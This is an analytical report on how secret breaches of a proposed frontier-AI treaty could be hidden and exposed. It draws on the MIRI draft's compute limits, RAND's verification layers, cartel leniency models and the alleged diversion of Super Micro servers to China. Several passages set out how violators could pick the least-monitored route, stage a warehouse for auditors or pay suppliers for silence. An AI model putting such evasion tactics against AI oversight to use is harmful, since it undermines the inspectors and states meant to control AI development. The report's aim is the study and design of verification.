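# Which secret violations of an AI treaty need several companies to collude, and which of those self-reporting could expose

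## What an AI treaty would forbid and whose help a violator would need

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states that limits AI training, the chips used for it, or the research behind it, and that gives each party some means of checking on the others. No such treaty is in force for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Researchers have written drafts, and much of their effort goes into the problem that a state that signed, or a company under its laws, might secretly continue what the treaty forbids. A covert violation is a breach that the violator hides from the other parties and from inspectors.

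Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. One tool they use is leniency, which is immunity or a reduced penalty for a participant that confesses and gives evidence against the others. Usually only the first to come forward gets full immunity. Leniency works by giving each conspirator a reason to confess before the others do, so it needs several conspirators that can decide independently. Its usefulness for enforcing an AI treaty would therefore depend on how many separate organisations a secret violation requires. Nobody has yet broken an AI treaty, so the evidence has to come from analogies with fields such as export control, nuclear smuggling, corporate fraud and biological weapons, and it is only as good as those analogies.

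### The limits in one draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team thinks that AI much smarter than humans would plausibly lead to human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward such systems and leave existing AI services running. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses, but those numbers make it possible to work out what breaking the rules would take.

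The draft's central limit is on the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). States would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an already trained model (post-training, which includes fine-tuning) above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a new model only with written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and only with techniques from an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, nobody would need permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the 10²⁴ limit would allow.

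AI chips are processors built for training and running large models, such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a set of these chips in one place or working together over fast links. Because chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be housed in a facility declared to inspectors, and each state would keep a register of these clusters, updated every 90 days. Other articles would require monitoring of chip factories and ban research that makes powerful AI much cheaper to train.

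A run of C operations on N chips takes C/(N × r) seconds, where r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second. For an H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic at half its theoretical speed, r is about 10¹⁵. The smallest banned training run, 10²⁴ operations, would then take two years on 16 chips, 117 days on 100 chips or twelve days on 1,000. At the draft's prices, 100 chips cost roughly $3 million, which a fairly ordinary company could afford. The post-training limit is even easier to break, because reaching it takes only about ten weeks on 16 chips, and a cluster of exactly 16 does not have to be registered.

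A covert violation can therefore be a very small undertaking or an industrial one. The number of helpers it needs will vary accordingly.

### Eight inputs and their suppliers

A large secret training run would need chips, servers to hold them, a building, electricity, network equipment, people to operate the machines, researchers and money. In an appendix on finding existing clusters, Scher and colleagues describe many of the traces these inputs leave. They write little about network links and money, so for those this report has to rely on ordinary commercial practice.

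| Input | Usual supplier | What the supplier would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few rivals, often through distributors | The quantity, the buyer, and an order out of proportion to the buyer's known business |
| Servers | Manufacturers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo | The delivery address, and later the requests for repairs and spare parts |
| Building | A landlord, a data-centre developer, construction firms | Rows of racks and heavy cooling, unmistakable from inside |
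| Electricity | A utility, or a seller of generators | A large load, and the substation or line to carry it |
| Network | Makers of switches and cables, telecoms carriers | Equipment meant for joining many AI chips, and the capacity of the line to the outside |
| Operators | A hosting or cloud company, or the developer's own staff | How many machines run, how hard, and for whom |
| Researchers | Almost always the developer's own staff | The model itself and the size of the run |
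| Money | Investors, lenders and banks, or a state budget | Big payments for hardware with no product to explain them |

Chips come from the fewest suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory they use. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, though they note that China has its own emerging supply chain.

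Electricity use is a weaker sign of a secret data centre than is often assumed. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a hundred need 70 kilowatts before cooling, which is unlikely to attract a utility's attention. A cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts and a power connection that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues rely on power monitoring only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites of that size, are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even a very large load can be innocent, since aluminium smelters draw comparable power. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would visit smelters to check that none had been converted into a data centre.

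Most of these traces can reveal that a cluster exists but not what it is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, warns of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". A distributor that ships a thousand processors to a plausible buyer knows only about the sale, and a utility knows only how much power the site draws. The operators of the machines know more, since a long training run keeps many chips busy together for weeks, and the researchers know what the work is for. This limits what confessions from suppliers could expose. The companies that a violator would find hardest to replace, above all the chip makers, may not know they are helping, and the people who know most usually work for the violator.

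### Principals, parties and insiders

The principal is the developer or state that wants the violation and gains most from it. An independent party is an organisation whose help the violation needs and which makes its own decisions. The principal can neither give it orders nor reliably punish it. A knowing party is an independent party that knows what its help is for, or has good reason to suspect it. The chip distributor with the plausible buyer is an independent party but not a knowing one, so it knows of no violation to report.

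An insider is an individual employee or contractor who knows of the violation. Suppose a developer trains a model above the limit in a hall rented from a hosting company, whose managers have worked out what the machines are doing and kept quiet. The developer is the principal and the hosting company is a knowing party. A technician at the hosting company who writes to the inspectors on her own initiative is a whistleblower, whether or not she took part in the violation. Her employer may oppose the disclosure as much as the developer does. If the hosting company's board instead decides to hand over its contracts and power logs and admit that the company helped, the company has confessed. Self-reporting is the general term for disclosure by any organisation or person that took part, so it covers the board's decision but would cover the technician's letter only if she took part herself.

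The effective number of parties to a violation is the number of participants after merging all those that answer to the same principal. The names on contracts are a poor guide to this number, because a subsidiary, a shell company and a state-owned utility can all answer to one principal. A confession from any of them would then in effect be a confession by the principal. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that deliberately undermines the search for chips on its own territory. If its government also controls the builder, the power company and the operator, the effective number may be one, however many organisations take part.

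### What leniency gives and what it asks

The Department of Justice sets out the American leniency rules in *Criminal Enforcement*, the antitrust chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors. A company gets the most protection if it confesses before the department's Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard of the cartel from anyone else. The company and any current directors, officers and employees who cooperate then avoid criminal charges for the conduct it reports. In return, the company must report the wrongdoing promptly once it discovers it, confess candidly and completely, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also do its best to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. A company that confesses later can still qualify if no other company has qualified and the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it,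 but the Division then decides whether to protect its staff.

The Division confirms an applicant's place in the queue with a "marker". To get one, the applicant needs only some evidence of a violation, a general description of the conduct and the industry, and its own name. Only one company at a time can hold a marker for the same conspiracy.

The Department of Justice refuses leniency to a company that coerced others into the scheme, and it requires that the applicant "clearly was not the leader or originator". An AI treaty with the same wording would exclude nearly every company that organized a violation. In the example above, the hosting company could get immunity by confessing, but the developer could not. The treaty's drafters could let organizers apply too, but then a company could plan a violation and also plan to avoid punishment by confessing.

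The other condition is that the confession must be "truly a corporate act", not isolated confessions by directors or employees. Individuals can apply for leniency themselves, and an employee who talks first may ruin the employer's chances. According to Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*, guidance from an American law firm, a whistleblower's report may allow the Justice Department to start investigating before the company comes forward, and the company can then no longer get the fullest form of leniency. The Antitrust Division now pays for such reports. PYMNTS's *Race to Report* (2026), an article on the new rewards programme, describes how it interacts with the older race among conspirators to confess first.

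None of this applies to AI under current law. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* explains that the policy is tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, and a treaty would need its own scheme. Other federal crimes fall under a separate department-wide policy on voluntary disclosure. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that only antitrust keeps its first-to-file rule.

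### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues ask how inspectors could verify that a state or company is following the rules. Their paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, covers large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. By the calculation above, 2,000 H100s running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times the MIRI limit. The MIRI draft would also forbid activity on a smaller scale than their methods are meant for.

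Under the framework, the owners and users of large clusters declare what hardware they have and what they run on it, using technical methods that keep models and data confidential. Inspectors must check the declared computing and look for undeclared computing. A developer can cheat in its declarations by misdescribing a run, or by describing it truthfully and hoping that no one spots the breach. It can also leave a run undeclared, either on a cluster that the inspectors know about or on one that they don't.

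A rational violator picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the chances along the four routes are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the whole system catches that violator with a probability of about min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), and improving detection on the other three routes adds nothing. Baker and colleagues call this an approximation because it leaves out violators who spread small breaches over several routes and those who accept more risk to save money.

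The routes differ just as much in whose help they require. A developer that falsely describes a run on its own machines may need no outside help. If it rents a cluster for an unreported run, the cloud company could notice. A hidden cluster requires sellers of chips and servers, as well as a builder and a power supplier unless the violator owns those businesses. A violator who feared confessions more than inspections would have reason to prefer the false description, which no leniency programme would expose.

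To cover all four routes, the paper proposes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. Violators could probably evade these until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three rely on personnel and would need relatively little preparation. They are whistleblower programmes (to which the MIRI draft also gives part of an article), interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three depend on the premise that large-scale AI takes a large workforce, and that a large group finds it hard to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues write that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. They expect the personnel layers to fail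 for small-scale uses of a powerful model, because so few people need to be involved.

The accomplices in that argument are individuals, whereas corporate leniency works on organisations. If one developer employs a thousand engineers on a secret project at its own site, any of them could blow the whistle, but there may be no other company that knows about the project and could report it. A project with ten engineers spread over three companies has far fewer potential whistleblowers, but any of the three companies might report it in exchange for leniency.

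The paper comes closest to discussing corporate self-reporting when it discusses blame. A cloud company or host government would probably notice a violation on its own machines or territory sooner than an international inspector would. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report such violations, so that silence could be treated as a sign of complicity. This duty would put the most pressure on companies like the hosting firm, which are close enough to the machines to suspect a violation and independent enough to report it.

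We can check the historical record to see how often real schemes have included a company in that position. For any scheme, from smuggled servers to a secret weapons programme, we can ask who had to help the principal, which helpers knew about the scheme, which of those could have confessed, and what exposed it.

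## Why leniency needs several independent parties

Someone who breaks a rule alone, and is careful about it, has only the inspectors to fear because nobody else can report him. People who break it together have to coordinate and monitor one another, so each ends up with evidence against the rest. In the survey *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, the economist Spagnolo treats this evidence as what makes leniency possible.

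How many parties leniency needs, and what has to happen before any of them talks, is easier to see with a small model.

### When silence is the better bet

Suppose a company gains b every year from helping with a covert violation. Each year there is a probability p that inspectors discover the violation without anyone's help. If they do, the company pays a fine F and the violation ends. The company values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ is a little less than 1.

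Call the value of staying silent V. This year the company earns b and expects to lose pF. With probability 1 − p it escapes discovery and faces the same situation next year, which is worth δV today. So V = b − pF + δ(1 − p)V, and solving for V gives

V = (b − pF) / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

A company with full immunity pays no fine, so confessing is worth R − L, where R is any reward and L is the loss from retaliation, such as lost customers.

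Suppose, for illustration, that b is $1 million, F is $10 million, p is 5 per cent and δ is 0.9. The value of silence, V, is then 0.5/0.145, or about $3.4 million. Confessing with full immunity, no reward and no retaliation is worth zero, so the company keeps quiet as long as V is positive, which requires b to be greater than pF. The company would have joined the scheme only if that condition held, so immunity alone gives it no reason to confess.

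Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, proved a version of this for cartels. In their model, the authority opens a review of an industry with probability α. If no firm cooperates, the review leads to a conviction with probability p, so a firm's risk of a fine before any review is αp. If leniency is open only to firms that confess before a review, none confesses, because each faces the same risk it accepted when it joined the cartel. Once a review has opened, the risk rises from αp to p, and confessing may be in a firm's interest.

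The American record fits this fairly well. The 1978 policy covered only firms that came forward before an investigation, and about one company a year applied. The 1993 revision admitted firms already under investigation, and applications rose to about one a month and later two a month. The revision also made immunity automatic for firms that came forward early enough, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from admitting late applicants.

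The result assumes that a company's position stays the same from year to year. But a distributor that sells one batch of chips earns its profit once and afterwards has only the risk of a fine. With the same numbers, silence after the sale would cost it 0.5/0.145, or $3.4 million, so immunity is the better choice unless retaliation would cost more. Plain immunity should therefore appeal more to a supplier whose work is finished than to one that is still paid every month.

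If the treaty offered immunity to lone violators, one could plan from the start to break the treaty, get what it wanted, then confess and go unpunished. To deter lone violators at all, the treaty would have to make the penalty for confessing nearly as large as the loss they could expect from staying silent. When several parties break the treaty together, it can give one immunity and still punish the others.

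### Raising the risk or paying a reward

Suppose inspectors ask to visit the building next door, and the company now puts its yearly risk of discovery at 15 per cent. Silence is then worth −0.5/0.235, or about −$2.1 million, and the company should confess if it can still get immunity. With these numbers, the value of silence falls to zero at a yearly risk of 10 per cent, where pF equals b.

Leniency therefore works alongside inspections and can't replace them. In *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), a note submitted to the OECD, the United States says that conspirators cannot control the risk of detection through loyalty alone. It recommends that enforcers "add more players to the game that the prisoners do not control", such as customers, suppliers and former employees. Motta and Polo find that leniency stops working when an authority has so few resources that it could rarely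 convict anyone unaided, because firms then have little reason to cooperate. A treaty would have this problem with clusters below about 100 chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to be very hard to find.

Inspectors may not need a strong case to get confessions if the conspirators can't tell how strong it is. Sauvagnat (2010), in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, models an authority that knows how strong its evidence is and a cartel that has to guess, and finds that the cartel's uncertainty can help the authority obtain confessions.

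The alternative is to pay a reward for reporting, which in the example would have to exceed $3.4 million plus the cost of retaliation. *Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo, 2004) proposes giving the first party to report the fines that all the others pay. With five parties and fines of $10 million each, the reward would be $40 million. If only one party is involved, there are no other fines, so the money would have to come from the treaty's own budget.

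An early version of Spagnolo's *Optimal Leniency Programs* concluded that programmes which only reduce or cancel sanctions cannot affect organised crime. The 2004 version accepts that they can, because they protect a defector from the fine and partly from its former partners' revenge. They also make it riskier to join a group in which anyone might defect.

### Fear that another party will confess first

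The fear of betrayal grows with the number of parties. Suppose that each party has a 2 per cent chance a year of confessing for reasons outside the calculation, such as a quarrel, a change of management or a bad conscience. Only the first to confess gets immunity, so every other party adds to the risk. With n parties, the yearly chance that the secret survives is (1 − p) × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹. Replacing 1 − p with this in the formula, and keeping everything else the same, gives the following values.

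| Independent parties | Chance that another party confesses within a year | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $3.4 million |
| 2 | 2.0% | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 4.0% | $0.7 million |
| 4 | 5.9% | −$0.3 million |
| 5 | 7.8% | −$1.1 million |

Silence stops being a company's best choice somewhere between three parties and four. A company is better off going to the inspectors first if it thinks the chance of another party confessing is above 5.3 per cent a year. The others can do the same calculation, so if one becomes nervous, the rest have reason to hurry. In the survey of leniency research in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand* (2019), Evgenia Motchenkova and Spagnolo credit Joseph Harrington (2008) with showing how the first-informant rule produces this "race to the courthouse" once an investigation starts. The US Department of Justice's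 *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008), since withdrawn, mentions companies that lost the race by a matter of hours.

The model also allows an outcome in which nobody reports. If each of the five is confident that the other four will stay quiet, silence is still worth $3.4 million to each, so they all stay quiet and their confidence is justified. Leniency increases what a party loses by wrongly trusting the others, but it can't guarantee that the parties will stop trusting each other.

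The chance that at least one party confesses is more useful to an outsider. If five independent parties each have a 2 per cent chance of confessing per year, the chance of at least one confession within three years is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26 per cent. If all five obey one principal, they act as a single party, and the chance is 1 − 0.98³, or 6 per cent. If the five are a developer, two of its subsidiaries, a hosting company and a chip distributor, the developer and its subsidiaries count as one party. That leaves three independent parties, and the chance is 17 per cent. If the developer organised the violation and the treaty bars organisers from leniency, as American antitrust policy does, only the hosting company and the distributor are eligible, and the chance that at least one of them confesses is 11 per cent.

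Barring the organiser from leniency has a less obvious drawback, because the hosting company no longer needs to worry that the developer who organised the violation will report it. Charistos (2019), in *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies*, finds that such a bar can raise or lower deterrence, depending on how strict it is and whether it exempts a ringleader that comes forward spontaneously.

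These percentages assume that the parties decide independently. Shared loyalty or fear breaks that assumption. Suppose three schemes out of four consist of old friends who will never talk, and in the fourth each party confesses with probability 8 per cent a year. The average probability per party is still 2 per cent a year, but the chance of a confession within three years in a scheme picked at random falls from 26 to 18 per cent. If all five companies fear the same security service, they may behave almost like one party even though they have separate owners. A careful principal would also pick partners for their loyalty, so the parties to a real scheme are likely to be less willing to confess than the average company.

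Nobody has measured how often companies would confess to breaking an AI treaty, so the 2 per cent figure only illustrates how the numbers combine.

### How leniency can make violations cheaper

A discount on fines also lowers the expected cost of breaking the rules. Suppose the yearly risk of discovery is 13 per cent. A company that would gain $1 million a year from a violation and risk a fine of $10 million expects to lose $1.3 million, so it stays out. If every participant can cut its fine to $3 million by confessing when the inspectors arrive, the expected fine falls to $390,000 and the violation becomes profitable. If only the first of five participants to confess gets immunity, and each is equally likely to be first, each has a four-in-five chance of paying the full fine once discovered. The expected fine is then $1.04 million, slightly more than the $1 million gain, so the company stays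 out.

Motta and Polo find the same two effects in their cartel model. Some firms that would have competed under full fines form a cartel because they can confess later for a reduced fine. Other cartels collapse because their members confess, when they would otherwise have survived an investigation. Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with enough resources to prevent cartels through full fines should not offer leniency, and that one with moderate resources should offer complete immunity. Their model assumes that firms resume colluding after each conviction. *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy* (Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano, 2025) finds a similar pattern without assuming it. When leniency is generous and collusion very profitable, firms collude for a while, confess to clear their record, and start again. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree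 of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) finds that leniency has no effect on sufficiently patient firms and may increase collusion.

The usual remedy is to reward only one confession. Motchenkova and Spagnolo report that most theoretical work favours this because it keeps firms racing to confess first and preserves most of the fines. The European Union also reduces fines for later applicants, which brings in more evidence but weakens the incentive to be first.

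A cycle of violation and confession would be worse for an AI treaty than it is for cartels. Prices can come down after a cartel ends, but an illegally trained model still exists after its developer confesses, and anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it. A treaty would therefore have to make immunity conditional on handing over the model and everything else the violation produced, and inspectors would have trouble checking that no copies remained.

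### Laboratory cartels and real ones

In *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent (2008) tested the theory on volunteers who played companies for money, competing on price in groups of three over many rounds. In some groups, members could not talk to each other, and in others they could discuss prices freely. A third set of groups could talk but faced a 15 per cent chance of detection and a fine whenever they colluded, and a fourth faced the same risk but could also report their own cartel in exchange for leniency. Players formed fewer cartels with leniency than with fines alone, and those cartels broke up sooner because members undercut the agreed price and reported the cartel.

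*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Maria Bigoni, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which pairs of players faced a 10 per cent chance of detection and a fixed fine. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that remained, partly because players used reports to punish partners who had cheated. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the player who reported also received a reward, which supports Spagnolo's case for paying informants. The stability of the surviving cartels suggests that the groups leniency fails to deter may be those whose members trust each other most.

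A later experiment by the same team, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), is closer to the treaty problem. In some sessions, the researchers set the chance of outside detection to zero, so players could be fined only if a partner reported them. A high fine still deterred collusion, and the effect grew when the reporting player got amnesty. Fear of betrayal can evidently substitute in part for inspections. However, the players were mostly strangers in a university laboratory, and none had to worry about retaliation from a partner outside it.

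Evidence from real cartels is harder to interpret because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. If leniency helps to detect cartels, discoveries should rise, but if it deters them, discoveries should eventually fall. Spagnolo points out that a completely successful programme would leave no cartels to prosecute. Nathan Miller (2009) studied American cases from 1985 to 2005 and found that discoveries rose after the 1993 revision, then dropped below their earlier level. Motchenkova and Spagnolo regard this as consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. They contrast it with Steffen Brenner's (2009) finding that the EU's 1996 programme, which offered neither full leniency nor a rule favouring the first informant, had no deterrent effect.

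Later studies have not settled how many cartels leniency prevents. Joan-Ramon Borrell and colleagues, in the same Competition Policy International collection, find across many countries that cartel discoveries rise soon after a leniency programme starts and fall later, which they attribute to deterrence. Alventosa and colleagues are less sure. They cite newer work that finds many repeat offenders among convicted cartels, and argue that companies may not be forming fewer cartels even if cartels end sooner. On balance, the evidence suggests that leniency breaks up some cartels of independent firms, especially when only the first to confess gets immunity.

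### How long large groups keep secrets

The number of individuals who know a secret is a separate matter from the number of companies. David Robert Grimes (2016), a physicist, tried to estimate how long conspiracies of different sizes could last, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If each of N people has a small yearly chance q of giving the secret away, he calculates the chance of exposure within t years as

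1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)).

He estimated q from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American health officials left Black patients untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He used the lowest figure, about four in a million a year, from PRISM, to be generous to conspirators. At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would very probably have come out within four years. To keep its chance of exposure over five years below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members.

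Grimes wanted to show that very large conspiracies are implausible, but his figures also imply that a small one would probably stay secret. If ten people know the secret for three years, the chance of exposure is about one in 8,000. With 1,000 people it is still only about 1 per cent. His FBI case gives a leak rate some sixty times higher, which raises the chance for 1,000 people to nearly a half. Three cases are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth.

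The estimate also uses only three secrets, all of which came out. It leaves out every conspiracy that succeeded, which probably makes q too high. Grimes counted the NSA's whole workforce of about 30,000 as knowing about PRISM, and if far fewer people knew, his figure understates how likely each of them was to leak. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large either one is.

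The formula also gives wrong results in some cases. The term 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ can never exceed 1, so the formula gives even a conspiracy of a billion people about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. In a variant where members die off over time, the calculated chance that the secret is already out eventually falls, which is impossible. The formula gives reasonable results for small groups, but like the calculation for five companies, it assumes that people decide independently.

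Even with a better estimate of q, the model would still describe whistleblowing by individuals, because a developer's employees increase N but not the effective number of parties.

### Rivals and suppliers

Most of this research concerns companies that sell the same thing and agree not to undercut each other. The members of a covert AI project would instead be a developer and its suppliers. The nearest thing in antitrust law is a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a company at another level of the market (the hub), such as a shared supplier or a software provider. The hub's links to the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors themselves is the rim.

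Companies in such an arrangement do confess. In 2003 Britain's Office of Fair Trading fined the retailers Argos and Littlewoods for fixing toy prices through their supplier, Hasbro, and waived Hasbro's own fine in return for its cooperation. The precedent is fairly encouraging because a supplier informed on its own customers. But the authority was already investigating Hasbro's dealings with its distributors, so the risk of detection had also risen.

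American law puts great weight on the rim, the agreement among the companies that deal with a common hub. *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech by Glad, the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, describes two cases about hotel-pricing software. Courts dismissed them mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. A secret AI project would usually have a hub but no rim. The chip distributor has no reason to make an agreement with the landlord or the power company, and may not know who they are. A treaty would therefore have to make each supplier liable for its own help, without relying on an agreement among the suppliers.

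Because no rim connects the suppliers, they also have less reason to race to confess. A member of a price-fixing cartel usually knows who the others are, because it has to watch their prices. A supplier may know only the developer at the hub. It can tell the inspectors about the developer but not about the other suppliers, and it has to guess how many others might confess before it does. If it believes that it is the only outsider involved, it will see little danger of another party confessing first. Inspectors could change this by announcing publicly that they had received a confession from somewhere in the industry, though they would be wise to do so only if it was true.

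Suppliers also lack one of the temptations that make cartels unstable. A cartel member that secretly cuts its price can win customers from its partners, then report the cartel to protect itself. Spagnolo argues that leniency deters best when the individual gain from cheating on the cartel is greatest. A hosting company makes no such gain by betraying a developer. If it confesses, it loses that customer and perhaps others who now see it as indiscreet, so L may be large and the reward would have to make up for that.

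The developer can also pay for silence. In the five-party example, each supplier needs to earn about $1.24 million a year for staying quiet to be worthwhile, $240,000 more than it earns at the start. The extra cost for four suppliers is less than $1 million a year. If a treaty offered a reward of $20 million, the developer would have to pay each supplier about $5.5 million a year to match it, or $22 million for all four. That would add heavily to the cost of a 1,000-chip cluster, whose chips cost about $30 million at the prices in the MIRI draft, but a state that badly wanted the model might still pay. Members of an ordinary cartel are less able to buy each other's silence, because each earns only its share of the inflated prices. Large unexplained payments are also risky, because they may alert a supplier that had suspected nothing.

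Leniency could even help the developer discipline its partners. Sauvagnat cites a 2006 study by Paolo Buccirossi and Spagnolo on illegal deals between two parties, who can't go to court if one of them cheats. If either party can report the deal with little harm to itself, it can threaten to do so unless the other keeps its side of the deal. Excluding the organiser from leniency would weaken a developer's threat to report, which is a reason for the exclusion that a treaty's drafters might otherwise miss.

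A supply chain is more fragile than a cartel in that losing one member can stop it. A cartel of ten may keep prices high after one member leaves, but a data centre stops when it loses its power supply. An uneasy supplier can therefore halt the violation by withdrawing, as long as the developer can't replace it. Withdrawing brings no immunity for past help, so the supplier would still have some reason to report. But if it leaves quietly, the inspectors learn nothing and the developer can try again elsewhere.

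The smallest training run that the MIRI draft would ban takes twelve days on 1,000 chips. If each of five parties has a 2 per cent chance of confessing in a year, the chance that any of them confesses during those twelve days is about 0.3 per cent. Preparations would take longer and give the parties more time to change their minds. Even so, for short runs leniency would mostly produce confessions after the model is trained. Those confessions could still lead inspectors to the chips and prevent a second run.

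A confession is also worth less if the supplier knows little. Motta and Polo assume that any one firm's evidence is enough to convict the whole cartel. In *Optimal Leniency Programs when Firms Have Cumulative and Asymmetric Evidence*, Blatter, Emons and Sticher (2014) instead assume that each report only makes a conviction more likely and that some firms hold much better evidence than others. They find that deterrence can become more expensive if the best-informed firm stays silent. In an AI project, that firm would normally be the developer. A distributor has invoices and a delivery address, which might not convict anyone, but the address may be enough for inspectors who have a right to visit.

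A supplier that suspects nothing has nothing to confess, so it doesn't count as a party leniency could reach. The treaty could change this for some suppliers by requiring chip sellers and hosting companies to check their customers and penalising those that don't. The duty would have to cover deliberate ignorance, or suppliers would be safest asking no questions.

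## Chip smuggling: the diversion of Super Micro servers to China

American law requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, whether from the United States or from a third country. A Chinese company that wants thousands of these chips and can't get a licence needs other companies to buy them and pass them on, much as a developer breaking an AI treaty might. The analogy covers only how a violator gets its chips, because a smuggler's work ends at delivery and he doesn't need to know what the buyer will train.

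Super Micro Computer (also written Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. A criminal case involving its servers shows the whole supply chain in unusual detail, though most of that detail comes from accusations in an indictment. Of the three men charged, one has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one is a fugitive.

### What prosecutors allege

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom they call a "fixer". The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who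 had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers supposedly for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Company-1 through Taiwan, and Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack them and send them to China. Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the final user.

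Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them ended up in China, according to Mint's summary of the indictment. In the release, they put a figure on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there. News reports often describe all the servers Company-1 bought as smuggled, which is more than prosecutors allege.

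At the MIRI draft's price for chips, $510 million buys about 16,000 H100-equivalents and $2.5 billion buys 80,000. In about 17 hours, even 16,000 could complete the smallest training run the draft would ban.

Super Micro's own compliance team held back shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the US Commerce Department did its own check that December. Prosecutors say that both times the conspirators had prepared a warehouse to look as if the servers were still there.

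### Who knew, and who could have confessed

| Link | Did it know? | What it gained | What it risked | Whose law it could confess under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chip maker | Prosecutors do not allege it | Sales of the chips inside the servers | Tighter export rules | American, but it had nothing to confess |
| Super Micro, server maker | Its directors found no evidence that current senior managers did | About $2.5 billion in sales | Penalties, and its supply of Nvidia chips | American |
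| Liaw and Chang, Super Micro employees | Allegedly yes | More sales for their employer; the release mentions no personal sum | Up to 20 years in prison on the gravest charge | American |
| Sun, broker | Yes, by his own plea | Undisclosed | The same | American |
| Other brokers | Allegedly yes | Undisclosed | Prosecution, if American authorities can reach them | American |
| Company-1, buyer | Its executives allegedly did | Undisclosed | Prosecution and the loss of American suppliers | American |
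| Logistics firm | The release leaves this open | Its fees | Prosecution, if it knew | American |
| Customers in China | Allegedly dealt with through brokers | Chips they could not lawfully buy | Loss of American suppliers | American |

The last column is the same in every row because American export rules still apply to the chips once they are abroad. A broker in Taiwan or an executive in Southeast Asia would have to confess to a foreign government, which might ask him to travel to the United States and testify.

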